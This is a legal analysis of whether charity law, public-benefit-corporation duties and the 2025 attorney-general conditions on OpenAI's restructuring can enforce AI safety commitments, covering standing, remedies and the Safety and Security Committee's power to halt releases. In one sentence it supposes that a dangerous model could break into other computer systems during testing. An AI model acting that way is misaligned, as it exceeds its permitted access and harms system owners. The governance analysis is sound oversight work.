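# Can Charity Law and Benefit-Corporation Law Enforce AI Safety Missions?

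## Charitable purposes, benefit corporations and AI safety commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both have a public mission built into their legal form. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside profit. Both companies have also published promises about which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. These promises are largely company policy. Whether the legal duties attached to the missions can be used to enforce the promises depends on fairly old law about charities and directors, most of it written for disputes over money.

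### The duty to a charitable purpose

A charitable purpose is the public aim stated in a charity's founding documents, and the law binds the charity's assets to that aim. OpenAI's incorporator filed its founding certificate in Delaware on 8 December 2015. A copy is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed to register as a charity in California. Under the certificate, the corporation exists to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" for the public's benefit. It has no stock, so nobody owns it. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit a director or any other private person. If it dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government.

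That purpose clause does not include the word "safe", although OpenAI's 2017 form said it wanted to help the world "build safe AI technology". The current mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's own history of the organisation (2024) dates that wording to 2019 and calls it a rephrasing of the original goal. However, the Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) dates the AGI mission to the incorporation in 2015. Anyone who wants to enforce OpenAI's purpose must first settle which wording counts.

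The two main forms of charity are the charitable trust and the nonprofit corporation. In a charitable trust, someone holds property and must use it for a charitable purpose. A nonprofit corporation has no owners and is run by a board. Courts sometimes treat a nonprofit corporation's assets, or gifts to it, as if a trust held them, so the phrase "charitable trust" appears in disputes about OpenAI even though OpenAI is a corporation.

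Whether a charity is a trust or a corporation affects how strictly a court will judge the people who run it. *Oberly v. Kirby*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1991, concerned a charitable foundation that owned about 15% of a company called Alleghany. Fred Kirby ran the foundation and chaired Alleghany. In 1985 the foundation's board agreed to swap its Alleghany shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the public as the beneficiary of charities, challenged the swap and asked the court to apply trust law, which all but forbids trustees to deal with themselves. The court refused because the foundation was a corporation, and people who found a corporation choose rules that are "far more flexible and adaptable" than the "strict and unyielding principles" of trust law. Under the corporate rules the swap could stand if it was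 fair to the foundation, and the court found that it was.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it falls on the flexible side of that line. But the judges said that because a charity exists for a limited purpose, the people in charge owe it "a special duty" to further its aims and protect its property. The corporation has no power to do anything that puts those aims under "a palpable and identifiable threat". A lawsuit over safety against OpenAI's nonprofit could well rest on those words. The test is fairly hard to meet, since a general worry that a model is dangerous would not obviously amount to an identifiable threat to the charity's goals.

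The purpose can also change. Under the bylaws OpenAI filed in California in 2017, the directors were the nonprofit's only members, and the members elected the directors and voted on amendments to the certificate. The directors could therefore vote to reword the purpose they had a duty to pursue. The clause dedicating the corporation's property to its original purposes might still prevent them from spending assets it already held on a new purpose.

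### Directors, courts and stockholders

Directors of every Delaware corporation owe it fiduciary duties, which are duties of care and loyalty. *The Delaware Way*, an official state guide to Delaware company law, explains both. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and putting its interests ahead of one's own. It begins with keeping the corporation within its charter and the law. Care means learning the important facts before deciding and critically reviewing what managers supply. Courts enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Even then, a company's charter may excuse directors from paying damages, though it may not do so for disloyalty.

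The business judgment rule also protects directors. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest in a decision, and they make it in good faith and with due care, a court will presume the decision was proper and will not second-guess it, even if it turns out badly. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware Supreme Court extended the same deference to charities.

For AI safety, I suspect, this restraint matters more than the wording of any duty.

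Suppose OpenAI's directors read the test results, hear from their experts and approve the release of a risky model. A critic may call that a betrayal of the mission, but the directors can reply that releasing models fulfils it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described people's use of ChatGPT as one of the most direct fulfilments of the mission he could imagine, in a published letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also wrote to California's attorney general, quoting the statement in its Charter, a published set of principles, that to be effective "OpenAI must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" (OpenAI, 2025). A court that accepts the directors' good faith has no obvious reason to prefer the critic's reading. The critic would do better to show that the directors had a conflict of interest or ignored an explicit term in a governing document.

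The case also needs a plaintiff with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. In a business corporation, stockholders are the natural candidates. Open Casebook, a corporate law text, distinguishes direct suits, in which stockholders assert their own rights, from derivative suits, which they bring on the corporation's behalf. Derivative suits are usually against the directors, who are unlikely to sue themselves. A nonprofit without stock has no stockholders who could sue, so the job falls mainly to the attorney general.

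A public benefit corporation (PBC) has both stockholders and a public purpose. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty does not require them to put the public benefit first.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which AI risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. It promises not to deploy a model that reaches the lower one, High, until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The upper threshold,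 Critical, applies even to models OpenAI doesn't plan to release. A model would reach Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

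In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to meet that threshold.

No member of the public is a party to OpenAI's promise to halt. OpenAI wrote the framework and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI can also change the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version left room for releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

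Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules again in August 2026, just as Astra approached the Critical threshold. OpenAI was also adding monitoring and had paused some training, so the rewrite does not necessarily weaken the rules. Still, a promise is hard to enforce on its own if the company can reword it just as it falls due.

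Legislation now covers some AI safety commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The separate Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The company's legal mission is one of the few means an outsider might use to try to enforce those additional commitments.

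### OpenAI's changes of legal form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research nonprofit funded by donations, with no products or commercial revenue. It says it raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, an early director.

By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first round at 100 times the investment. Investors signed agreements accepting that the duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. On paper, this was a stronger commitment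 than a public benefit corporation's balancing duty.

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October, after news of the plan came out, and OpenAI published its reasons for the change on 27 December. The subsidiary would become a PBC with ordinary stock and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hold shares and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed capital from investors who wanted conventional equity, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission.

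On 5 May 2025, OpenAI reversed its position and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the chair, wrote that the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI still went ahead with the move to a PBC and replaced the capped returns with ordinary stock.

The change took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit (called the "NFP" in the official documents) became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both attached conditions. California's are in a memorandum of understanding signed with OpenAI and dated 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025). Jennings announced Delaware's the next day with a Statement of No Objection. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would not oppose the plan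 in court.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group at closing, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the Group through special voting rights, which let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake. But when the new structure began, every Foundation director except one also sat on the Group's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

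Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with no parent charity. A body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of its directors.

### Five questions for each case

Five questions determine whether a company's legal purpose can make its safety promise enforceable. They apply equally to an AI developer and to a chocolate maker controlled by a charitable trust.

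1. What is the duty? Directors who must put safety first have less room than directors who must weigh it against profit.
2. What counts as breach? A bad outcome is rarely enough under the business judgment rule, so the wording of the duty and the directors' conduct both matter.
3. Who may act? It may be an attorney general, a stockholder, a donor, or a parent body with the power to dismiss the board. Some of them may lack the information or the will.
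4. What can a court or regulator order? Damages do not recall a model. An order to stop a release might prevent the harm.
5. Can it happen before harm is done? OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, so the useful moment may come before the public knows that a model exists.

The Kirby foundation case is a warning about the fifth. The foundation's certificate required at least three members at all times, and for eleven years Fred Kirby was the only one. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that this violated the certificate and believed a timely suit would have succeeded. But by the time his siblings sued, in August 1986, he had filled the places with his wife and children, and the claim was moot. The dispute over the share swap did get a ruling on its merits. The swap went through in late 1985, the trial opened in October 1989, and the final judgment came in June 1991. By comparison,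 OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold and confirmed on 1 September that it had.

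## Who may sue over a charity's purpose, and what a court can order

A charity exists for the public, but a member of the public who thinks it has abandoned its purpose can almost never sue it. *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a law-school text from CALI, states the general rule that beneficiaries of a charitable trust have no standing to enforce the trustees' duties. Donors also lack standing unless the terms of the trust grant it. The power to sue belongs to the state attorney general or another public official. Courts and legislatures have made exceptions, mostly for insiders.

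### Why the attorney general sues for the public

If a trustee squanders a fund meant for someone's niece, the niece can sue. Writing for California's Supreme Court in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, Traynor (1964) gave the usual explanation of why charities are different. A charity's beneficiaries are an indefinite group, so nobody in particular can enforce the trust, and there is seldom anyone willing to sue or able to represent the public properly. The attorney general enforces the trust instead, a practice that began in the early common law.

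The rule also protects charities from harassing suits. If anyone could sue, a charity might spend its money on lawyers instead of its purpose. OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity, so a rule that let beneficiaries sue would allow anyone to sue OpenAI, including its competitors.

Critics answer that attorneys general have too much else to do, and the California Attorney General (2022) has partly agreed. In a brief to the state's Supreme Court, the office said that it supervised well over 100,000 organisations and that registered charities held more than $854 billion in assets. It said that, working alone, it could not "reasonably investigate all alleged wrongdoing" and might never hear of some of it. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article, argues more bluntly that enforcing the terms of gifts cannot be a priority for an office with so many other duties.

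The other complaint is that enforcement depends on politics. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rethinking Who Can Sue a Charity* describes a Connecticut case in which the state's Supreme Court narrowly held that donors could not sue the University of Bridgeport for ignoring the conditions on a gift. Two dissenting judges objected that a charity could now double-cross a donor "with impunity unless an elected attorney general does something about it".

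The first complaint applies to OpenAI only in part. Two attorneys general reviewed its restructuring, so they did not overlook it, though they may know little about what its unreleased models can do. The political complaint applies better. The recitals in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI credit the company with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefit to the state's economy. An official who asked a court to stop OpenAI's main product would be opposing a large local employer.

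### Directors, officers and members

The plaintiffs in *Holt* were three trustees of a California college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasizes muscles, bones and manipulation. They asked for an order to stop the other 23 trustees, who had resolved to drop "osteopathic" from the college's name and seek accreditation as an ordinary medical school. The attorney general had already reviewed the plan, decided that it was not "detrimental to the public interest", and refused to let the three sue in the state's name.

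The court let the trustees sue anyway, with one judge dissenting. Trustees are few, have a duty to manage the charity, and are the most likely to find out about a breach, so the worry about harassing suits hardly applies to them. The attorney general would still be a party and represent the public.

Traynor added that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. A charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, and using them for some other good purpose is still a breach. This rule helps a plaintiff when the purpose is narrow, because a departure is easy to see, as when a college of osteopathy becomes a general medical school. OpenAI's purpose is itself a public benefit, so it would be much harder to show that the directors had served the public interest but departed from that purpose.

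California's legislature later wrote a list of permitted plaintiffs into law. Under section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, these people may sue over a breach of a charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer;
- a director;
- a person with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back);
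- the attorney general, or a relator, meaning a private party whom the attorney general permits to sue.

The first four must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

A board can often get rid of a director whose lawsuit it dislikes. This happened to Debra Turner, the plaintiff in *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), who sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a California charity created by her late partner. His disinherited son threatened to contest the trust that was to fund the charity, and the other directors supported a settlement that came to $15 million. Turner opposed it, and in May 2017 she sued four fellow directors for breach of charitable trust and self-dealing. At the next board election, in November, those four nominated one another and nobody nominated her. The lower courts then threw out her case because she was no longer a director.

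California's Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Section 5142 and two related sections let a director "bring an action", and Turner was a director when she brought hers. Guerrero reasoned that the opposite rule would invite accused directors to end a lawsuit by voting out the person who filed it. The court also refused to apply the rule for business corporations, under which stockholders who sell their shares can no longer pursue their derivative suits. Selling ends a stockholder's financial stake in the suit, but a charity's director usually never had one.

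The protection begins only when the director files suit, so the wording of section 5142 does not cover someone who loses the seat first. The American Law Institute's Restatement on charitable nonprofits would also let former board members sue if they lost their seats for trying to address the harm. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and academics, and its Restatements are influential summaries of US law that courts may follow but are not bound by.

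Turner's victory took more than six years from her first filing, and all it settled was that she could carry on.

Members can sue too, if the charity has any. They must have been members when the disputed transaction took place, and they must either ask the board to act before suing or explain why they did not. At the Prebys foundation the directors were the only members. OpenAI's 2017 bylaws had the same arrangement, so under those bylaws anyone able to sue as a member would already have been able to sue as a director.

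### Donors, people with a special interest, and relators

A donor who attaches conditions to a gift is in a much better position to sue than one who simply gives. In 2000 a foundation gave UCLA $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The agreement specified who could hold the post and required yearly accounts. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's San Francisco medical school for the same purpose. The donor sued in 2003, alleging among other things that UCLA had appointed someone unqualified. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable gift.

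A California appeal court rejected that defence in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005). It held that the gift was a contract with a condition attached, so a party to it could sue. The court added that even if the gift had created a charitable trust, the attorney general's power did not "in this type of case" prevent the donor from suing.

The scope of those last words is contested. When OpenAI (2025) asked a federal court to dismiss Elon Musk's charitable-trust claim before trial, it argued that they cover only donors who kept a reversionary interest, citing federal district court decisions that read the case the same way. But after a breach, the UCLA donor's money would have gone to San Francisco, not back to the donor. The safer reading may be that the donor could sue because it had a specific written agreement about what would happen after a breach.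 A donor to OpenAI without such an agreement would struggle under either reading.

The Restatements have moved in the donors' favour. The second Restatement of Trusts, which Traynor followed, allowed suits by trustees and people with a special interest. The third also allows suits by the settlor, the person who created the charitable trust. The judge in Musk's case accepted that basis for his standing at an early stage. OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted the change. It also argued that under the same Restatement a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so a donor would need restrictions on the particular gift and could not rely on the mission in the charity's founding documents. If that is right, a donor who gave because of OpenAI's safety mission but did not restrict the gift to that purpose has no trust to enforce.

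People with a special interest in a charity can sometimes sue even if they never gave to it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Rules on Who Can Sue Are Constantly Evolving* describes a federal judge who let hospital patients challenge the conduct of the hospital's trustees. According to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions*, such a plaintiff usually belongs to a small class of beneficiaries. A charity meant to benefit all of humanity has no such class. Someone might try to show a particular exposure to a model, for instance as the target of a cyberattack, but being harmed by a charity's subsidiary is different from being one of the few people the charity was set up to help.

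Anyone else can ask to become a relator. In California, the applicant submits a draft complaint and explains why the case should go forward in the people's name, and the proposed defendant has 15 days to object. A successful applicant posts a $500 undertaking and must cover the costs of the case. The attorney general can rewrite the complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage. Relator status is therefore useful when the attorney general agrees with the complaint but lacks the staff to pursue it, but not when the attorney general disagrees. The office rejected Musk's application for relator status.

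### Which state's law applies

The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and charitable assets in California. Under the "internal affairs" doctrine, one state's law should govern a corporation's internal workings, normally that of the state that chartered it. The California Attorney General accepted this in the 2025 memorandum, under which the Foundation's directors owe their duties "in accordance with Delaware law". Disputes about the memorandum itself go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

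California's power to supervise the Foundation comes from a separate source, the state's charity supervision law (Government Code section 12580 and following), which covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. A California official can therefore investigate and sue, while the court applies Delaware law to decide what the directors had to do.

Private plaintiffs' right to sue is less certain. OpenAI argued that section 5142 does not apply to it, because the code defines "corporation" in that section as one organised under California's nonprofit law, with exceptions that don't cover OpenAI. It added that no court had applied the section to a corporation from another state. This is a litigant's argument, though it follows the definitions closely. If it is correct, a dissenting OpenAI director would lose the clearest right to sue and would have to rely on the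 older reasoning in *Holt* or on Delaware law.

In Delaware, too, the attorney general is the main enforcer. Under the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Trustees of the New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), the attorney general is usually a necessary party to suits about how trustees run a charitable trust. Delaware's courts (2026) described the attorney general's "long-standing common law responsibility" to protect the beneficiaries of Delaware charities. The attorney general had filed an objection in that case even though the dispute was about the date on which a small foundation's only director took office.

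In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about the Kirby family's foundation, both private plaintiffs and the attorney general brought claims. Fred Kirby's three siblings sued after he removed them from the board. The attorney general intervened and supported their claim that Fred had entrenched himself, but also accused the siblings of breaching their own duties by voting for the disputed share swap. The Delaware Supreme Court decided both sets of claims. However, much of the siblings' case was about who validly sat on the board, which is different from a dissenting director asking a judge to enforce the charity's mission against colleagues. Such a suit looks possible in Delaware, but it has less legal support than it would for a California charity.

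### What California's attorney general can do

Charities must register with the attorney general and report on their finances, as OpenAI began to do in 2017. The attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purpose, and can demand records and sworn testimony. This may be the most useful power for enforcing an AI safety mission, since the evidence of a breach would probably be test results and internal messages that no outsider has seen.

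The attorney general can then sue. Under section 12598 of California's Government Code, the office can recover its reasonable legal fees and costs, including auditors' fees, from the defendants in a charitable trust case. This partly answers the complaint that attorneys general have small budgets, although the office must pay its lawyers and experts until the case ends.

Section 12596 gives the attorney general ten years from when the claim arose to sue. Private plaintiffs often have far less time, such as three years for fraud claims in California. The longer limit helps the attorney general challenge old decisions about a charity's structure or assets, but it makes little difference when a model is dangerous and the attorney general would have to act within weeks.

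### What a court can order

Section 5142 allows a suit to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for or to otherwise remedy" a breach. In practice the main options are these:

- **Injunction.** The court orders the charity or its directors to do something or to stop. The plaintiff need not wait for the damage, since the trustees in *Holt* could sue over a breach that was only threatened.
- **Declaration.** The court rules on what the purpose is and whether a planned act would violate it.
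- **Accounting and repayment.** The directors must explain what happened to the charity's assets and make good any losses. The money goes to the charity and not to the person who sued.
- **Removal of directors.** For California charities, a court can remove directors for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and can bar them from re-election for a time.
- **Change of purpose.** Under a doctrine called cy-près, a court can sometimes approve a new purpose when the old one has become unworkable.

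Only an injunction could directly stop a model release, and it would be hard to get. Because OpenAI Group releases the models, a court would have to either extend the injunction to the Group or order the Foundation's directors to use their control over it. The directors have that power through the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But ordering them to use it would replace their opinion of the model with a judge's, which the business judgment rule discourages. A plaintiff would do better to ask for a narrower order, such as one barring a release until the committee completes a review that the governing documents require.

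Contracts are another obstacle. In a suit under section 5142, a court may not block the performance of a contract unless everyone who signed it is a party to the case. It also may not do so if one of them has already paid or relied on the contract in good faith, without knowing of the charitable restriction. If OpenAI had sold access to a model in advance, this rule might protect its customers. A suit filed before the company signs such contracts avoids the problem, but outsiders know least at that stage.

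The plaintiff would also need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that keeps the situation unchanged until trial. The trustees in *Holt* objected to resolutions the board passed in May and June 1961. By the time the Supreme Court allowed their suit to proceed, in August 1964, the college had long since changed its name.

A declaration could affect a release indirectly if it led the board to change its mind, and removing directors could do so if their replacements took a different view. Repayment would come too late to affect the release.

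### Who could sue the OpenAI Foundation

| Would-be plaintiff | Standing to enforce the purpose? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ChatGPT user | Almost certainly not | Belongs to the general public; buying from the Group gives no special interest in the charity |
| An employee | No, unless also an officer of the Foundation | Can take evidence to an attorney general or apply to be a relator |
| A donor | Only with a conditional gift or some retained right | A gift for general purposes is probably not enough in California |
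| A dissenting director | Probably, if section 5142 applies; less certain under Delaware law | Has a duty to the charity and inside knowledge, but should file before losing the seat |
| A rival charity | No | Sharing OpenAI's aims gives it no interest in OpenAI's assets |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Supervises charities with assets in the state, wherever they incorporated |
| Delaware's attorney general | Yes | Represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities |

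The rival charity's position would change if a donor had given OpenAI a gift with conditions and named the rival to receive it if OpenAI broke them, as UCLA's donor named UC San Francisco. The dissolution clause in OpenAI's founding certificate would not help the rival, because it names no particular charity.

A dissenting director has the best combination of standing and information of any private party who might sue. There may be few such directors, though, because the two boards overlap, so most directors would be suing over decisions they had helped to make.

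## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's change of legal form after the company accepted about twenty commitments. They could have asked a court to block the change, but they negotiated instead. Several of the commitments concern safety, and these go further than OpenAI's founding certificate in specifying how the company must make safety decisions. The commitments also give the two officials regular information without requiring them to open an investigation.

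### The reviews and the campaigns against the deal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, one of her main concerns was whether the nonprofit would be treated fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half.

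In September 2025, while the talks were still going on, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to the letter as quoted in *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete.

Two coalitions had asked for action against OpenAI's original plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, but they wanted quite different remedies. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, asked Bonta to sue. The petitioners argued that OpenAI's nonprofit board had already shown that it could not protect the charity's assets, because investors and staff had forced it to take Altman back within days of dismissing him in November 2023. The petitioners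 therefore wanted the assets fully valued and transferred to a separate nonprofit with an independent board.

Their model was California's approach in the 1990s, when regulators made nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that became businesses fund independent foundations. Ebrahim writes in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that one such insurer, Health Net, had to give a foundation 80% of its equity in 1992.

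The other coalition, Not For Private Gain, brought together former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups who wanted the nonprofit to keep control. In *An Open Letter* (2025), the coalition argued that no amount of money would serve the charitable purpose as well as control over a leading AI company. It relied on the test from *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case about the Kirby foundation, and called the loss of control a "palpable and identifiable threat" to OpenAI's purpose.

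OpenAI rejected the petition's claims. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, it said that a full understanding of the facts would show it complied with its legal obligations.

By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Not For Private Gain replied that this was not enough. The business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also kept objecting. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

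The final terms are closer to the demands in Not For Private Gain than to those in the petition. The nonprofit kept control, and the company's certificate now puts the mission first, but only for decisions about safety and security.

### How the Foundation controls the company

Under paragraph 2 of the California memorandum of 27 October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through a special type of share, Class N common stock. While the Foundation holds this stock, it alone appoints the Group's directors, and it can remove them.

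The Foundation may give up the stock, and paragraph 2 leaves that decision, "if ever", to the Foundation's own board. The board would have to justify the decision as good for the mission. It would probably also have to notify the attorney general first, since paragraph 19 requires notice of a change of control, but it would not need the attorney general's permission.

Under paragraph 7, the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to, among other things, change the part of the Group's certificate that states its mission, sell the company, or create other shares that can vote for directors. These vetoes also last only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock.

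Investors have some power over the board too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that, under the Group's certificate, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove directors, though the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the equity at closing, so removing a director against its wishes would take about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. That would be difficult, but it would get easier if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

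Paragraph 3 requires the Group's mission to be identical to the Foundation's, and the Foundation's mission to remain as stated in its certificate "as of the Recapitalization". Paragraph 19 requires notice of changes to the Group's mission but does not expressly require it for changes to the Foundation's. Because the two must match, though, the Foundation could hardly reword its own mission without triggering that notice.

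### Decisions about safety and security

Paragraph 8 is the most important for AI safety. In it, OpenAI agreed to write an exception to a PBC's usual balancing duty into the Group's certificate. On "safety and security issues", the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

Suppose delaying a model for three months would make it safer but cost the Group a billion dollars. The directors of an ordinary PBC could decide that the delay was not worth the loss to stockholders, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to give that loss any weight.

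Directors could still, however, consider money as a means to the mission. OpenAI has long argued that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology turns out, and staying there is expensive. A director could say that the billion dollars matters because it pays for the next model, which will benefit humanity. Paragraph 8 does not clearly rule this out. A court would have to decide whether the director sincerely had the mission in mind, and the business judgment rule would favour the director. The clause would probably be most useful against a board that left evidence of its motives, such as messages about the share price just before a release.

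The other difficulty is that the memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except that they include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. The term must cover whether to release a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether it covers how much computing power safety researchers get, or whether OpenAI lobbies against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the clause did not explicitly extend to lobbying. Any issue outside the clause falls under the ordinary balancing duty.

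Paragraphs 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board whose chair may not be a director of the Group. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all meetings of the Group's board and receives the information its directors get.

The Foundation and the Group must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract and any important amendments, as well as advance notice of important changes to the committee's authority.

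The public knows less about these powers than the attorney general does. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the committee's authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), so outsiders cannot tell which actions need approval.

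It is also unclear whether the committee can stop OpenAI from training a model. The committee oversees both "model development and deployment", but paragraph 11 mentions halting only releases. The words "up to and including" might even mean that halting a release is the strongest measure available. This matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold, the higher of its two risk levels, applies during development. A Critical model could do damage without being released, for instance by breaking into other computer systems during a test.

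The memorandum gives the committee a power but doesn't state when the committee must use it. An attorney general who thought the committee had wrongly approved a model would have to rely on its members' existing duty, as Foundation directors, to serve the mission.

### Reports, notice and experts

The Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year (paragraph 17). This goes beyond Delaware law, which does not require PBCs to report to the public. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior staff of the Group must be available every quarter, or more often if needed (paragraph 18). OpenAI must also provide "timely information" about its operations.

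Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of the Group;
- a change to the Group's mission in its certificate;
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or significantly weakens its Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

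None of them requires the attorney general's approval. If the office objects, it must persuade a court to intervene. Three weeks is not long to prepare a case, but the period does not begin until the office has a notice that includes all the material facts.

The attorney general may also hire experts to review these transactions and charge the Foundation the reasonable cost (paragraph 20), which helps an office with a limited budget examine a complicated share sale. The paragraph does not cover hiring experts to test a model.

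The notice rule may not cover repeal of the safety-only clause. Repeal would not change the mission's wording or the Foundation's stock, so OpenAI could argue that it owed no notice. The Foundation would still have to approve the repeal, and the attorney general could argue that the repeal violated paragraph 8, but might not learn of it until afterwards.

The conditions also don't require OpenAI to tell the attorney general when a model crosses a risk threshold or when the company plans to release such a model. This might come up at a quarterly meeting, but OpenAI could discover a dangerous ability and release the model between two meetings.

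### The Delaware statement

Delaware's conditions are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for almost every commitment, including the safety-only clause, the committee's powers, the annual report and the 21 days' notice. The main differences are that only California has commitments about keeping both headquarters in the state and about charitable assets there. The headquarters commitment comes first in California's memorandum. Obsolete writes that OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal the company might leave the state if it did not get its way.

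The documents also differ in form: California's is an agreement that both sides signed, while Delaware's is a statement that the attorney general does not object, which Jennings issued on condition that OpenAI make the commitments. If OpenAI broke one, the obvious consequence would be that Jennings could object again. A claim for breach of contract would be less straightforward than in California. But Jennings could sue the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit for breach of duty without any contract, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and she represents its beneficiaries. After the deal, she said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

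### What binds OpenAI, and who could enforce it

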